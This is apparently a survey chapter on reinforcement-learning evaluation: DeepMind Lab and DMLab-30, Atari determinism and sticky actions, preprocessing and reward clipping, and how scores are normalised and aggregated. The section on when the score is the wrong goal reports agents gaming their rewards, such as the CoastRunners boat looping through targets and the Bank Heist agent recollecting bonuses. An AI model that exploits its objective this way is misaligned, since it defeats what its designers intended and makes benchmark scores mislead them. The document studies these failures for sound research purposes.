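Castro similarly argues that Atari remains useful, even though many researchers consider ALE saturated, meaning that further gains are hard to get and scores no longer separate good algorithms well. In Castro's view, researchers can still use it to find out why a method works, for instance by looking at which games it improves scores on and how sensitive it is to its settings. This is a good reason to keep easy tasks as diagnostic tests, but it does not justify treating a small lead on them as progress.

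### DeepMind Lab

An Atari screen usually shows much of what matters at that moment, and a MuJoCo robot's observation gives its joint positions directly. DeepMind wanted to study agents that instead see only a small part of a large world and have to remember the rest. *DeepMind Lab* (Beattie, Leibo and colleagues, 2016) describes the platform the company built for this, which uses the engine of the 1999 shooting game Quake III Arena.

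The agent observes the world through first-person colour images. Researchers can add the depth at each pixel and the agent's velocity, although Beattie and colleagues found that images and rewards were enough for training. Each action is a list of seven whole numbers that control looking, moving, jumping, crouching and firing a tagging device, so the agent can do several of these at once. The game pauses after each observation until the agent responds, so a slow program loses no game time.

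The first release had four kinds of level:

- **Fruit gathering.** The agent earns a small reward for an apple and a large one for a melon, and loses a little for a lemon.
- **Fixed mazes.** The layout never changes, but the agent starts at a random place. In some levels the goal also moves between episodes.
- **Random mazes.** The program generates a new maze for every three-minute episode.
- **Laser tag.** The agent earns 1 point each time it tags an opponent controlled by the game.

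An agent needs memory to do well in the mazes. When it reaches the goal, it goes back to a starting point and can collect the reward again. In a fixed maze with a moving goal, the best plan is to search for the goal once and then return to it by the shortest route, using knowledge of the layout from earlier episodes. In a random maze, the agent also has to learn the layout during the episode. A policy that responds only to the current image can't do this well, because two corridors may look the same but lead to different places.

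This favoured agents with *recurrent* networks, which carry information from one step to the next. *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer et al., 2018) used a recurrent layer for DeepMind Lab but not for Atari, where it gave the network the four most recent observations instead.

The platform also allowed experiments on what agents perceive. *Psychlab* (2018) describes a simulated psychology laboratory inside DeepMind Lab, where an agent can take the same visual tests as a person. These tests showed that one agent, UNREAL, learned faster about large objects than about small ones, a specific fault that an average score would not have revealed. The researchers therefore gave it a simple version of the human eye's sharper central vision, and its scores rose on both Psychlab and standard tasks.

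### DMLab-30

In February 2018, DeepMind announced DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks for training one agent to do many things. Soyer, Purves and Espeholt (2018), in *Scalable agent architecture for distributed training*, explain that the goals and settings vary as much as possible, while the form of the observations and actions stays the same. DeepMind's *Releases* (2020) names the levels, which fall into seven groups:

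| Group | Levels | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Explore | 8 | Finds goals or objects in mazes |
| Rooms | 5 | Solves puzzles, such as opening doors with single-use keys |
| Language | 4 | Follows written instructions or answers questions |
| Laser tag | 4 | Tags one or three opponents |
| Psychlab | 4 | Takes psychology tests, such as visual search |
| Natlab | 3 | Forages for mushrooms in natural-looking terrain |
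| Skymaze | 2 | Plans a path that it cannot retrace |

One of the rooms levels copies an experiment on animal memory. The agent searches for a hidden platform, receives a reward on finding it and then starts again from another position. *Towards Human-Like RL* (2023) notes that the first search is hard, but that remembering the location lets the agent go straight there on later attempts.

Espeholt and colleagues introduced the 30 tasks with IMPALA, an actor-critic algorithm that runs on many machines. Many copies of the agent, called actors, play at the same time and send their experience to a central learner, which updates the network. The learner may have changed the policy several times before an actor's experience arrives, so the algorithm reweights that experience to correct for the difference.

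Each task was scored as a percentage of human performance, capped at 100%. *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that without this cap, an agent could earn a very high average from superhuman reactions on a few tasks while failing at others. The best version of IMPALA averaged 49.4%, compared with 23.8% for A3C, an older method. IMPALA took about 10 hours to reach the level that A3C approached after seven and a half days.

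A single agent trained on all 30 tasks, without being told which one it was playing, scored slightly higher than 30 separate agents trained on one task each (46.5% against 44.5%). However, the separate agents all used the same settings, which were not tuned to each task. Still, the single agent did better on laser tag and language tasks in particular, which suggests that learning one task helped with others.

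Methods that can process a lot of experience have an advantage on DMLab-30. On the desktop computer that Beattie and colleagues tested, one maze level ran at about 1,000 frames per second with a graphics card and small images, and at 200 without the card. At 1,000 frames per second, a single copy would need almost four months to produce 10 billion frames. IMPALA processed up to 250,000 frames per second on many machines. Evaluation also takes many episodes. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) reports using 500 per level because returns vary more than on Atari.

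The suite does not meet ALE's criterion of independence, since DeepMind designed the tasks and first used them to demonstrate its own algorithm. The result may still be valid, but it doesn't show how large IMPALA's lead would have been on tasks chosen by others.

Agents soon exceeded human scores on some of the tasks, but the harder levels could still distinguish between methods. *Bootstrap Latent-Predictive Representations for Multitask Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports scores after 10 billion frames of training. Plain reinforcement learning reached 139% of human performance on one language task and 124% on a small maze, but only 42% on a large mushroom-foraging map. Training the agent to also predict a compressed description of future observations raised the foraging score to 93%.

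### How far researchers still use DeepMind Lab

DeepMind Lab has aged less well than the other two suites. *Unity* (2018), which presents a competing platform, criticised its decades-old engine for unrealistic physics and for limiting agents to a first-person view. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023), which presents another competitor, points out that researchers have to write new experiments in Lua, which fewer of them know than Python. Installation is another obstacle because, according to the project page, DeepMind supplies only source code, with build instructions specific to Linux on one type of processor. As of May 2024, the latest release was from December 2020.

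Researchers continued to use the levels after that. *A Generalist Agent* (2022) describes Gato, a single network that learned from recordings of many kinds of task, including 254 DeepMind Lab levels. *Towards Human-Like RL* (2023) used several DMLab-30 tasks to study how to stop agents from shaking and spinning unnaturally.

Other datasets and benchmarks also reuse parts of the platform. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue includes recordings from five of the levels, so researchers can train on them without running the game engine. Memory Maze, a newer benchmark described on Ecosyste.ms, uses the maze generator from DMLab-30 to test whether an agent remembers where objects are. Its largest maze was designed to be solvable for people but too hard for the best reinforcement learning methods of the time. People averaged 67.7 out of a possible 87.7 points on that maze.

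## Randomness, preprocessing and reward in the environment

Researchers who use an Atari game as a task have to decide whether the game includes randomness, how often the agent acts, what the agent sees, which rewards it learns from and when an episode ends. Each setting can change an algorithm's score even if the algorithm stays the same.

### Scoring well from memory

The Atari 2600 had no source of random numbers, and the original version of ALE started every episode of a game in the same state. The same sequence of joystick moves therefore always produced the same result. An agent could find a sequence that scored well, memorise it and replay it without using the screen. Such a policy is *open-loop*, while a *closed-loop* policy chooses each action based on what the agent observes.

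Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, describe the Brute, an algorithm that exploits this determinism. It stores every *history*, meaning every sequence of actions and observations since the start of an episode, as a path in a branching tree. It learns as follows:

1. Play an episode by following the best sequence found so far, with an occasional random action.
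2. Add the new history and its rewards to the tree.
3. Work backwards from the end of the episode and update the value of each action along the path.

The update is

q(h, a) = r + γ max q(h′, b)

where h is the history so far, a is the action, r is the reward and h′ is the history after that action. The maximum runs over the next actions b, and untried actions count as minus infinity. Because the game never varies, one try is enough to learn what an action does after a given history. The value is also a guaranteed minimum, since the Brute has already found a sequence that earns it and can repeat that sequence exactly.

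Machado and colleagues trained the Brute and DQN for 50 million frames on five games, once in the deterministic environment and once with *sticky actions*, where the environment sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
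| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In Asterix, the Brute scored nearly twice as much as DQN in the deterministic version but only about a tenth as much as DQN with sticky actions. DQN's score dropped by no more than the normal variation between its runs. The Brute did poorly at some games even without randomness, but in an earlier evaluation with a different procedure, it had beaten the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games. A high score in the deterministic environment was therefore weak evidence that an agent had learned to respond to the game.

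In this experiment, DQN trained from scratch with sticky actions. The result shows that DQN can learn without determinism, but leaves open whether the policies it had learned in the deterministic games contained memorised sequences.

### How sticky actions work

Let a be the action that the agent chooses at frame t, and let A be the action that the environment carries out. With stickiness p,

Aₜ = aₜ with probability 1 − p

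Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁ with probability p

Machado and colleagues recommend p = 0.25. Suppose the agent has been moving left, switches to right and keeps choosing right. At each frame, the environment moves left again with probability p, independently of what happened before. For the old action to continue for exactly k more frames, the environment has to repeat it k times in a row and then accept the new one:

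P(k) = p × p × … × p × (1 − p) = pᵏ(1 − p)

The paper prints the formula as (1 − p)ᵏp, with p and 1 − p swapped. This must be an error, because it would give the new action only a 25% chance of taking effect at once, when the definition gives it 75%. With the correct formula, pᵏ(1 − p), the chance of a delay of exactly one frame is about 19%, and of exactly two frames about 5%. The average delay is p/(1 − p), or a third of a frame.

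A delay this short hardly affects an agent that responds to the screen, but it ruins a memorised sequence. If the sequence changes action 100 times, the chance that every change takes effect immediately is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or less than one in a trillion. After the first delay, the game may no longer match anything in the Brute's tree.

The agent can also change its action during a delay. In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid and loses a life by jumping off the edge. An agent about to land on the edge can choose to do nothing, and the old move will probably stop before it carries the agent over. With a fixed delay, the agent would have to wait and would fall more often.

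### Other sources of randomness

Before sticky actions, researchers tried several other remedies. DQN's evaluation began each episode with a random number of "no-op" actions, up to 30, during which the agent does nothing. This changes the starting state, but the game remains deterministic afterwards, and methods like the Brute still do well. In Freeway, waiting at the start has no effect.

*Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) started evaluation episodes from positions that a human player had reached. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, DQN's score in Alien was 42.7% with no-op starts and 7.1% with human starts. In Asterix it fell from 70.0% to −0.5%. These drops suggest that DQN depended on familiar openings, which the sticky-action experiment could not show. However, its score in Assault rose from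 246% to 685%. Human starts also change how many points are available, so they don't test robustness alone. For instance, a full game of Pong is worth 21 points, but an agent that starts late in the game can't earn them all.

Gym used random frame skips, in which each action lasts for a randomly chosen number of frames. This disrupts memorised timing, but the agent can't react until the action is over. The agent also has perfect reflexes, because each new action starts immediately. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones is harsher, since a single wrong move in Q\*bert can lose the agent a life. Sticky actions avoid most of these problems, and Castro lists a stickiness of 0.25 as ALE's current default.

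There is less agreement on whether training should also include randomness. Go-Explore, an algorithm for games with rare rewards, achieved the best results on Montezuma's Revenge by training without it. Its developers argued for separate benchmarks with and without randomness in training. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) preferred the same conditions for training and testing because realistic tasks rarely have a deterministic version to train on. A robot developer with a good simulator might disagree. Either choice is reasonable if the final test includes randomness and the paper describes the training conditions, but the two kinds of result don't belong in the same ranking.

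### From the screen to the agent's input

Castro compares the Atari software with the Markov decision process that algorithms assume. Several settings that papers often treat as technical details turn out to change parts of the mathematical problem:

| Part of the decision process | Settings that change it |
|---|---|
| States and observations | Frame skipping and frame stacking |
| Actions | Full or reduced action set |
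| Starting states | No-op actions at the start |
| Rewards | Reward clipping |
| Transitions | Sticky actions, ending an episode at a lost life |

With *frame skipping*, the agent chooses an action and the environment repeats it for several frames, usually four. Atari games run at 60 frames per second, so the agent makes 15 decisions per second. Frame skipping speeds up training and simplifies the learning problem, because fewer decisions separate an action from its consequences.

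The software then combines the last two skipped frames by taking the brighter value of each pixel. Some Atari games drew an object only on every other frame, which people didn't notice because old television screens faded slowly. An agent that received single frames might never see the object. The software also converts the image to greyscale and shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels.

*Frame stacking* gives the agent its four most recent images together, because a single image doesn't show motion. With a frame skip of four, the oldest and newest images are 12 frames apart, so the agent sees about a fifth of a second of history. This is enough to detect motion, but too short to show a room the agent left a minute ago. Castro concludes that ALE is a partially observable process, and that skipping and stacking are ways of coping with this.

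Castro measured the effect of such choices by training DQN on five games with five seeds per setting. Changing the frame skip, changing the number of stacked frames, and ending episodes at a lost life each had a large effect on the scores, even though the algorithm's equations stayed the same.

Frame skipping also causes confusion about how long an agent trained. *Beyond The Rainbow* (Clark, Towers and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers sometimes use "frames" and "steps" interchangeably, although 200 million frames are only 50 million steps at the usual skip of four.

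### Clipped rewards

A point in Pong is worth 1, while eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600. With the same learning rate for both games, the updates may be far too small in one or far too large in the other. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), the first DQN paper, addresses this by setting every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training. This *reward clipping* let DQN use the same settings on every game, but it also prevents the agent from distinguishing large rewards from small ones.

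The agent therefore learns to collect rewards often, whereas the benchmark score is the sum of the unclipped rewards. These goals conflict in Bowling, where Toromanoff and colleagues found that their agent learned to avoid strikes and spares because knocking down pins one at a time produces more separate rewards. A run of strikes ends in one large reward, which clipping reduces to 1.

van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, replaced clipping with a method they called Pop-Art. It keeps running estimates of the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the learning targets Y, and trains the network to predict (Y − μ)/σ. When μ and σ change, the same network output would suddenly stand for a different value. Pop-Art therefore adjusts the weights w and the offset b of the network's last layer at the same moment:

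w_new = (σ / σ_new) w

b_new = (σb + μ − μ_new) / σ_new

With this correction, the network's estimates in real points stay exactly as they were, and only the scale on which it learns has changed.

With Double DQN, a version of DQN that is less prone to overestimating values, Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of 57 games. The overall averages do not show the large changes in individual games. In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent valued ghosts no more than pellets, while the Pop-Art agent chased ghosts and scored more. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly and advance to the next level, which earns many points at once. The clipped agent shot at anything that moved, and this safer strategy scored more in the long run.

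Training on true rewards can thus lower an agent's score because the agent is short-sighted. Both agents used a discount factor of 0.99, which gave little weight to rewards more than about a dozen seconds away. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that clipping rewards, like discounting them, gives the agent a different objective from the one researchers use to evaluate it.

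### Buttons, lives and the clock

The reduced action sets in many libraries make exploration easier but give the agent information about the game. The reduced set for some games has differed between versions of the Atari library, and Toromanoff and colleagues attribute a failed attempt to reproduce a Breakout result to this difference. They followed Machado and colleagues in using all 18 actions in every game.

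In Breakout, the player also has to press the fire button to launch the ball. An agent that doesn't discover this can fill its memory with experience in which nothing happens. Some software presses the button automatically when the game resets, so the agent doesn't have to discover this itself.

Most Atari games give the player several lives. DQN was trained on episodes that ended when the agent lost a life, but tested on full games. Ending an episode early can help an agent learn to survive, because the learning target includes no reward after the episode ends, but Machado and colleagues cite evidence that it can also hurt performance. They recommend ending episodes only when the game is over, because using the life counter gives the agent extra information about the game.

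An intermediate option is to continue the game after a lost life but have the learning algorithm treat the loss as the end of an episode. Because the game continues, the agent still practises its later parts. Clark and colleagues compared their agent with and without this signal and concluded that the two sets of results aren't comparable.

Time limits can change scores even more. Some researchers stopped a game after five minutes and others after 30. In easy games such as Atlantis, a good agent never dies and its score grows steadily, so the longer limit multiplies the score by about six. Several leading algorithms had almost identical scores in Atlantis because they had all reached the 30-minute limit.

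Toromanoff and colleagues therefore removed the limit, which exposed faults in the emulator. BattleZone sometimes froze, and more than 20 hours of random actions neither earned a reward nor ended the game. They then set a limit of 100 hours and ended any episode that went five minutes without a reward. In Asterix, the score counter returns to zero at one million, which the environment reports as a reward of minus one million. An agent that plays almost perfectly can therefore finish with any score between zero and a million, so a weaker agent may appear to beat it.

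### Different defaults

Researchers usually leave some of these settings at their software library's defaults, which differ between libraries. Castro found that Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL, two popular collections of learning algorithms, end training episodes by default when the agent loses a life, while Gymnasium and Dopamine, another research library, do not. ALE's defaults include sticky actions but also the reduced action set, so they match only part of the advice that Toromanoff and colleagues adopted.

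The differences persist in recent papers. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) uses all 18 actions and ends episodes only when the game is over. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) uses Stable-Baselines3 and treats a lost life as the end of an episode during training.

Defaults can also combine in unexpected ways. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) reports an effective frame skip of 16, because the environment repeated each action for four frames and a wrapper multiplied that by four. The agent therefore made fewer than four decisions per second instead of 15. All the paper's Atari runs used the same skip, so in this respect they can be compared fairly with each other, but not with scores from other papers.

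Toromanoff and colleagues estimated how much such choices can matter for a leading algorithm. They retrained Rainbow, which combines six improvements to DQN, with sticky actions, all 18 actions and no information about lives. They measured scores as a percentage of the distance from random play to the human world record. Rainbow's median was 2.61%, compared with 4.20% from the originally published scores. This gap of 1.59 percentage points is nearly as large as the 1.8-point gap between DQN and Rainbow when both trained under the same rules.

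Part of the gap may have causes other than the environment. The original scores came from the best version of each agent during training, while the new ones were averages over the latest 100 episodes, and most games had only one new run. The experiment also changed three settings at once. Since sticky actions barely affected DQN in the earlier tests, the other two changes, to the action set and the life signal, may account for much of the drop. Even so, a reader comparing published scores could easily have mistaken a difference in settings for several years of algorithmic progress.

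### When the score is the wrong goal

Even if researchers agreed on every setting, the reward might not measure what they care about. In Bank Heist, bonuses reappear when the player changes level. Toromanoff and colleagues found that their agent learned to collect the same bonus repeatedly until time ran out. They saw similar loops in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham.

The Bank Heist agent also scored poorly, so the benchmark correctly recorded a failure. The agent had found an easy source of small rewards and stopped exploring for better ones. This kind of failure is harder to detect when looping earns the highest score.

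That happened in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that OpenAI had included in an internal benchmark for racing. In *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), OpenAI's Jack Clark and Dario Amodei explain that they wanted the agent to finish the course quickly and preferably ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress, but they assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced.

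The agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and hit three targets, timing each lap to reach them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than any boat could earn by completing the course normally, so a table of benchmark scores would have made it look like an excellent racer.

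DeepMind (2020) describes this as a failure of *reward shaping*, the practice of giving an agent extra rewards on the way to a goal. Shaping can change which policy is best unless the rewards have a particular form, known as potential-based:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ gives each state a number, such as how far along the course the boat is. Without discounting, a boat that circles back to where it started loses as much reward as it gained. The targets in CoastRunners, by contrast, gave reward on every lap.

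However, the targets were part of the game's own scoring system, not a training aid added by OpenAI, so CoastRunners meets the criterion of independent design set by Bellemare and colleagues. The designers could expect people to want to win the race, so they did not need a score that captured that goal by itself.

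## From game scores to one number

A full Atari evaluation gives researchers a separate score for each of 57 games, and the scales differ enormously. A perfect score in Pong is 21, while strong agents score hundreds of thousands in Alien. To rank two algorithms, researchers convert the scores to a common scale and then combine them. Choices at either step can change which algorithm ranks first.

### The human-normalised score

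The usual conversion is

normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

where each term is an average score in the same game. Random play gets 0, and an agent that matches the reference human gets 1, or 100%. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, used this formula to present DQN's results, with a professional games tester as the human. DQN reached more than 75% of the tester's level in more than half of 49 games.

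Games still count unequally after the conversion. In Pong, random play scores −20.7 and the tester scored 14.6, so the maximum score of 21 converts to (21 + 20.7) / (14.6 + 20.7), or 1.18. In Time Pilot, the tester beat random play by only 1,661 points. *Agent57* (2020), which presents an agent built to beat the human reference in every game, reports a score of 405,425 there, or 242 after conversion. In an average over games, that result counts about as much as 200 perfect results in Pong. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position* that the formula also assumes difficulty rises in proportion to the score.

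### Who the human was

The human player used as a reference has changed. In the original ALE paper, Bellemare and colleagues reported the average score over five games of a beginner who had never played an Atari console, intended only as a rough guide. The professional tester used for DQN usually scored far higher. Researchers still use the tester's scores, which *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists as fixed references.

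| Game | Random play, ALE paper | Beginner | Random play, DQN paper | Professional tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 288 | 620 | 210 | 8,503 |
| Boxing | −1 | −2 | 0.1 | 12.1 |
| H.E.R.O. | 712 | 6,087 | 1,027 | 30,826 |
| Seaquest | 108 | 156 | 68 | 42,055 |

The best learning agent in the ALE paper scored 665 in Seaquest, which converts to 11.6 times human level with the beginner as the reference but 0.014 times with the tester. In Boxing, the beginner did worse than random play, so the denominator would be negative and better play would lower the normalised score.

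Bellemare and colleagues left the beginner out of their scale, noting that people often play without trying to maximise the score and bring knowledge an agent lacks. One of their alternatives set 0 and 1 at the lowest and highest scores of 37 simple policies. Another used the lowest and highest scores among the algorithms being compared, which keeps every result between 0 and 1 but does not show how good the best one is. In Venture, for example, one of their agents got 1.0 even though no agent came close to a human score.

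The professional tester was not an expert in the individual games. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this standard reference as a person with two hours of play. Toromanoff and colleagues therefore looked up human world records, which exist for 58 of the 61 games they used. On the usual scale, the records have a median of 4,400% and a mean of 99,300%, compared with about 200% and 800% for Rainbow's published scores. With the record as 100%, their own improved version of Rainbow had a median of 3.1% and beat the record in four games.

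World records are a harsh standard because a record is one person's best game, often after hours of play, while an agent's score is an average over many episodes. Even so, agents have since come much closer to them. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* reports that a later agent, LBC, averages more than 10,000% on the usual scale and 77% on the world-record scale, up from 31% for the improved Rainbow. Human scores also depend on the playing conditions. In *Atari-HEAD* (2019), players had enough time to think about each decision, and they roughly matched or beat the world record in eight games.

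Two percentages are therefore comparable only if they are calculated from the same reference scores. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* notes that the random and human scores vary across the literature and uses the most common ones.

### Mean, median, IQM and optimality gap

Suppose two invented algorithms have each played eight games once, with these normalised scores in ascending order:

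| Algorithm | Scores |
|---|---|
| A | 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.9, 1.2, 1.5, 5, 40 |
| B | 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 2, 10 |

The *mean* is the sum divided by eight, which gives 6.1 for A and 2.1 for B. The score of 40 contributes 5 points to A's mean.

The *median* is the middle score, or here the average of the fourth and fifth. It is 1.05 for A and 0.95 for B. One huge score can't distort it, but it barely reflects games outside the middle two. A could score 0 in its three worst games and still have the same median.

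The *interquartile mean*, or IQM, is the average of the middle half of the scores. Dropping the two lowest and two highest leaves A with 0.4, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5, which average 1.00. B's middle four average 0.95.

The *optimality gap* is the average shortfall below 1:

gap = average of max(0, 1 − score)

Scores above 1 count as no shortfall, so extra points in a game the agent has already mastered don't help. A falls short by 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 in its four worst games, which gives it a gap of 0.33. B's gap is 0.19, and a smaller gap is better.

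| Measure | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.1 | 2.1 | A |
| Median | 1.05 | 0.95 | A |
| IQM | 1.00 | 0.95 | A |
| Optimality gap | 0.33 | 0.19 | B |

A paper could truthfully report that A wins on three of four measures. But a user who needs an algorithm that never fails completely should choose B, whose worst score is 0.3.

A *performance profile* shows where each algorithm is ahead. For every threshold τ, it gives the share of runs that score above τ:

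| Threshold τ | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| 0.45 | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| 0.95 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| 1.15 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| 20 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

B leads at low thresholds and A at high ones. Two of the single numbers are areas on the profile's plot. If no score is negative, the mean is the area under the curve, and the optimality gap is the area above it between 0 and 1. If one algorithm's curve is above the other's everywhere, that algorithm does better on all of these measures, but this rarely happens with many games.

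Such reversals also occur in published results. LSH, one of the first ALE agents, had a far higher mean than the rest, entirely because of its score in Zaxxon. *An Entropy Regularization Free Mechanism for Policy-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists a higher mean for IMPALA than for Rainbow (957% to 874%) but a lower median (192% to 231%).

### Published results with error bars

These single numbers also vary by chance from one set of training runs to the next. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured this variation on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games in which an agent gets only 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play, to learn each one. They ran five well-known algorithms 100 times each on every game, then repeatedly drew small sets of runs to see what a typical paper might have reported.

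The medians varied widely. The published figures ranked OTR above DER (both adapt Rainbow to small amounts of data), but the larger experiment suggested that DER may be better. The median was also biased, meaning that its average over many small experiments differed from the value that unlimited runs would give. For the algorithm SPR, using 5 runs instead of 100 shifted the expected median by 0.03, while SPR's improvement over another algorithm was 0.08. The size and direction of the bias depended on the algorithm, so it doesn't cancel out in a comparison.

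Some of the differences came from how researchers measured the scores. Researchers usually report performance at the end of training, but the scores for an algorithm called CURL came from a procedure closer to reporting the best result during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, its scores were far higher than CURL's published ones.

They recommended that papers report the IQM with an interval from a *stratified bootstrap*. It works like this for an experiment with five runs per game:

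1. For each game separately, draw five runs at random from the five available, allowing repeats.
2. Pool the drawn runs from all the games and compute the IQM.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Because the runs are pooled, the IQM leaves out the lowest quarter of all runs, not of the games. Its intervals were much narrower than the median's, so researchers could detect a given improvement with fewer runs. With three runs per game, however, the bootstrap had too little data, and its intervals were too narrow.

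Agarwal and colleagues applied these tools to published scores on several benchmarks. On the full Atari benchmark of 200 million frames, M-IQN's reported median was higher than Rainbow's, but the two intervals overlapped considerably. Researchers had considered C51 substantially better than DQN, but its interval overlapped with that of a DQN version that used a newer optimiser. These overlaps show that the evidence was weaker than the papers suggested, but they don't prove that the algorithms are equal. A proper test would compute an interval for the difference between them.

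On six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were reported to improve on. For Procgen, a suite of 16 games with generated levels, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the probability that a new method beats an older one on a randomly chosen game. For several claimed improvements, this probability was only 50–70%. For another, UCB-DrAC, it was 40–50%.

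The ranking on the full Atari benchmark also changed with the measure. Newer algorithms had gained on average, but they seemed to do worse in games where agents were still below human level. The IQM can miss this weakness because it leaves out the lowest quarter of the runs. Jordan and colleagues preferred the mean because finding an algorithm that works reliably on every problem requires a measure that includes failures. The optimality gap includes them too, but its target of 1 is the score of one games tester. Agarwal and colleagues allowed for other targets and did not claim to have found the best measure.

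### Weights that no algorithm can exploit

All of these measures give every game equal weight. If a suite contains ten similar shooting games and one maze, an algorithm that is good at shooting has an advantage only because of which games were selected. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposed calculating the weights instead, using a method called *Nash averaging*.

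They start with a table S that has a row for each agent and a column for each game, and rescale each column to run from 0 to 1. Then they imagine two players. One spreads weights p over the agents to make the expected score as high as possible, and the other spreads weights q over the games to make it as low as possible:

max over p, min over q, of Σ pᵢ Sᵢⱼ qⱼ

The solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing only their own weights. Each agent's rating is its average score across the games, weighted by q.

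If one agent scores 1 in shooting games and 0 in mazes, and another does the reverse, their plain averages on three identical shooting games and one maze are 0.75 and 0.25. The equilibrium puts half the weight on the maze and a sixth on each shooting game, so both agents get 0.5. Adding a hundred more copies of the shooting game would not change the ratings. If an agent led only because of a favourable weighting, the second player would move weight to the games that agent plays badly. An agent that ranks first without a tie is therefore rated only on the games where its rescaled score is lowest.

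Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to 20 agents on 54 Atari games, counting human play as one of the agents. The human tied for first place with the best algorithms. They concluded that the superhuman averages in the literature arose because ALE has many games that suit current algorithms and few that test specifically human skills.

The tie shows only that the human tester was strong in some games where the algorithms were weak, because all agents that receive any weight in an equilibrium must have equal ratings. An algorithm that beats the tester in every game, as Agent57 later did, would break the tie.

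The method also has drawbacks, some of which Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge. The weights depend on which agents are in the table. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that the equilibrium may base ratings on just a few tasks even when plenty of data is available, and that users can't give extra weight to tasks that matter more. The ratings are also less certain than with equal weights. In tests with eight algorithms on 14 small classic tasks, with 100 runs per task, Jordan and colleagues found an average interval width of 0.183 with equilibrium weights and 0.150 with equal weights. Researchers are still developing the approach, for example in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026), but most Atari papers still weight games equally.

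### Which games to include

Leaving a game out of the suite gives it a weight of zero. Researchers often do this to save money, since five runs on more than 50 games take over 1,000 days of computing on a single graphics processor. The original DQN paper used seven games, and later papers chose other subsets.

Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022), in *Atari-5*, looked for the five games whose scores best predict the median score over all 57. They collected published scores for 62 algorithms and took logarithms, because even normalised scores differed by orders of magnitude. For every possible set of five games, they then fitted a weighted sum of the five scores to the full median and kept the set with the smallest error on algorithms left out of the fit. That set was Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q\*bert.

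These five games predict the full median to within about 10%. DQN's seven games have an error of about 39%, worse than the 27% from Name This Game alone. Pong and the games that are hardest to explore are poor predictors, because most algorithms reach the maximum score in Pong and many do no better than random play in the hard-to-explore games.

An error of 10% is small compared with the gap between DQN and Agent57, but it can change the ranking of algorithms with similar scores. Over the full set of games, the median is 237% for IQN, an algorithm that learns the distribution of returns, and 227% for Rainbow. Atari-5 estimates 215% and 225%, which reverses their order. No subset can avoid this problem entirely, because two algorithms may differ only in a game that the subset leaves out. Because Atari-5 predicts the median, it also has the median's weaknesses.

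Castro showed that an arbitrary choice of games can dramatically change how DQN and Rainbow rank, even when the comparison uses five seeds, the IQM and bootstrap intervals, as Agarwal and colleagues recommend. The intervals don't capture this effect because they show how the result might vary with new runs on the same games, not with different games.

### One total or 57 results

Castro, who co-wrote the paper by Agarwal and colleagues, concludes that researchers should rely less on totals and analyse results game by game. An algorithm's sensitivity to its settings differs from game to game, so a total mixes games where the settings suit the algorithm with games where they don't. A total also can't show whether the gains come from games with something in common, such as rare rewards, which someone with a new problem needs to know.

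The main argument for totals is that they make it harder to pick favourable results. With 57 games and a 5% error rate for each comparison, about three games would show a difference between two identical algorithms, and an author could build an explanation around them. Results for individual games are also noisier than totals. Agarwal and colleagues found the bootstrap less useful for one game with a few runs than for all the runs together. A handful of games also can't support a claim that an algorithm works well in general.

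A paper can report both a total over games chosen in advance and the scores on individual games. The total tests whether a method helps overall, and the individual scores suggest why, an explanation that can then be checked with new runs. If researchers also publish the score of every run, as Agarwal and colleagues did, readers can calculate whichever measure suits their purpose.

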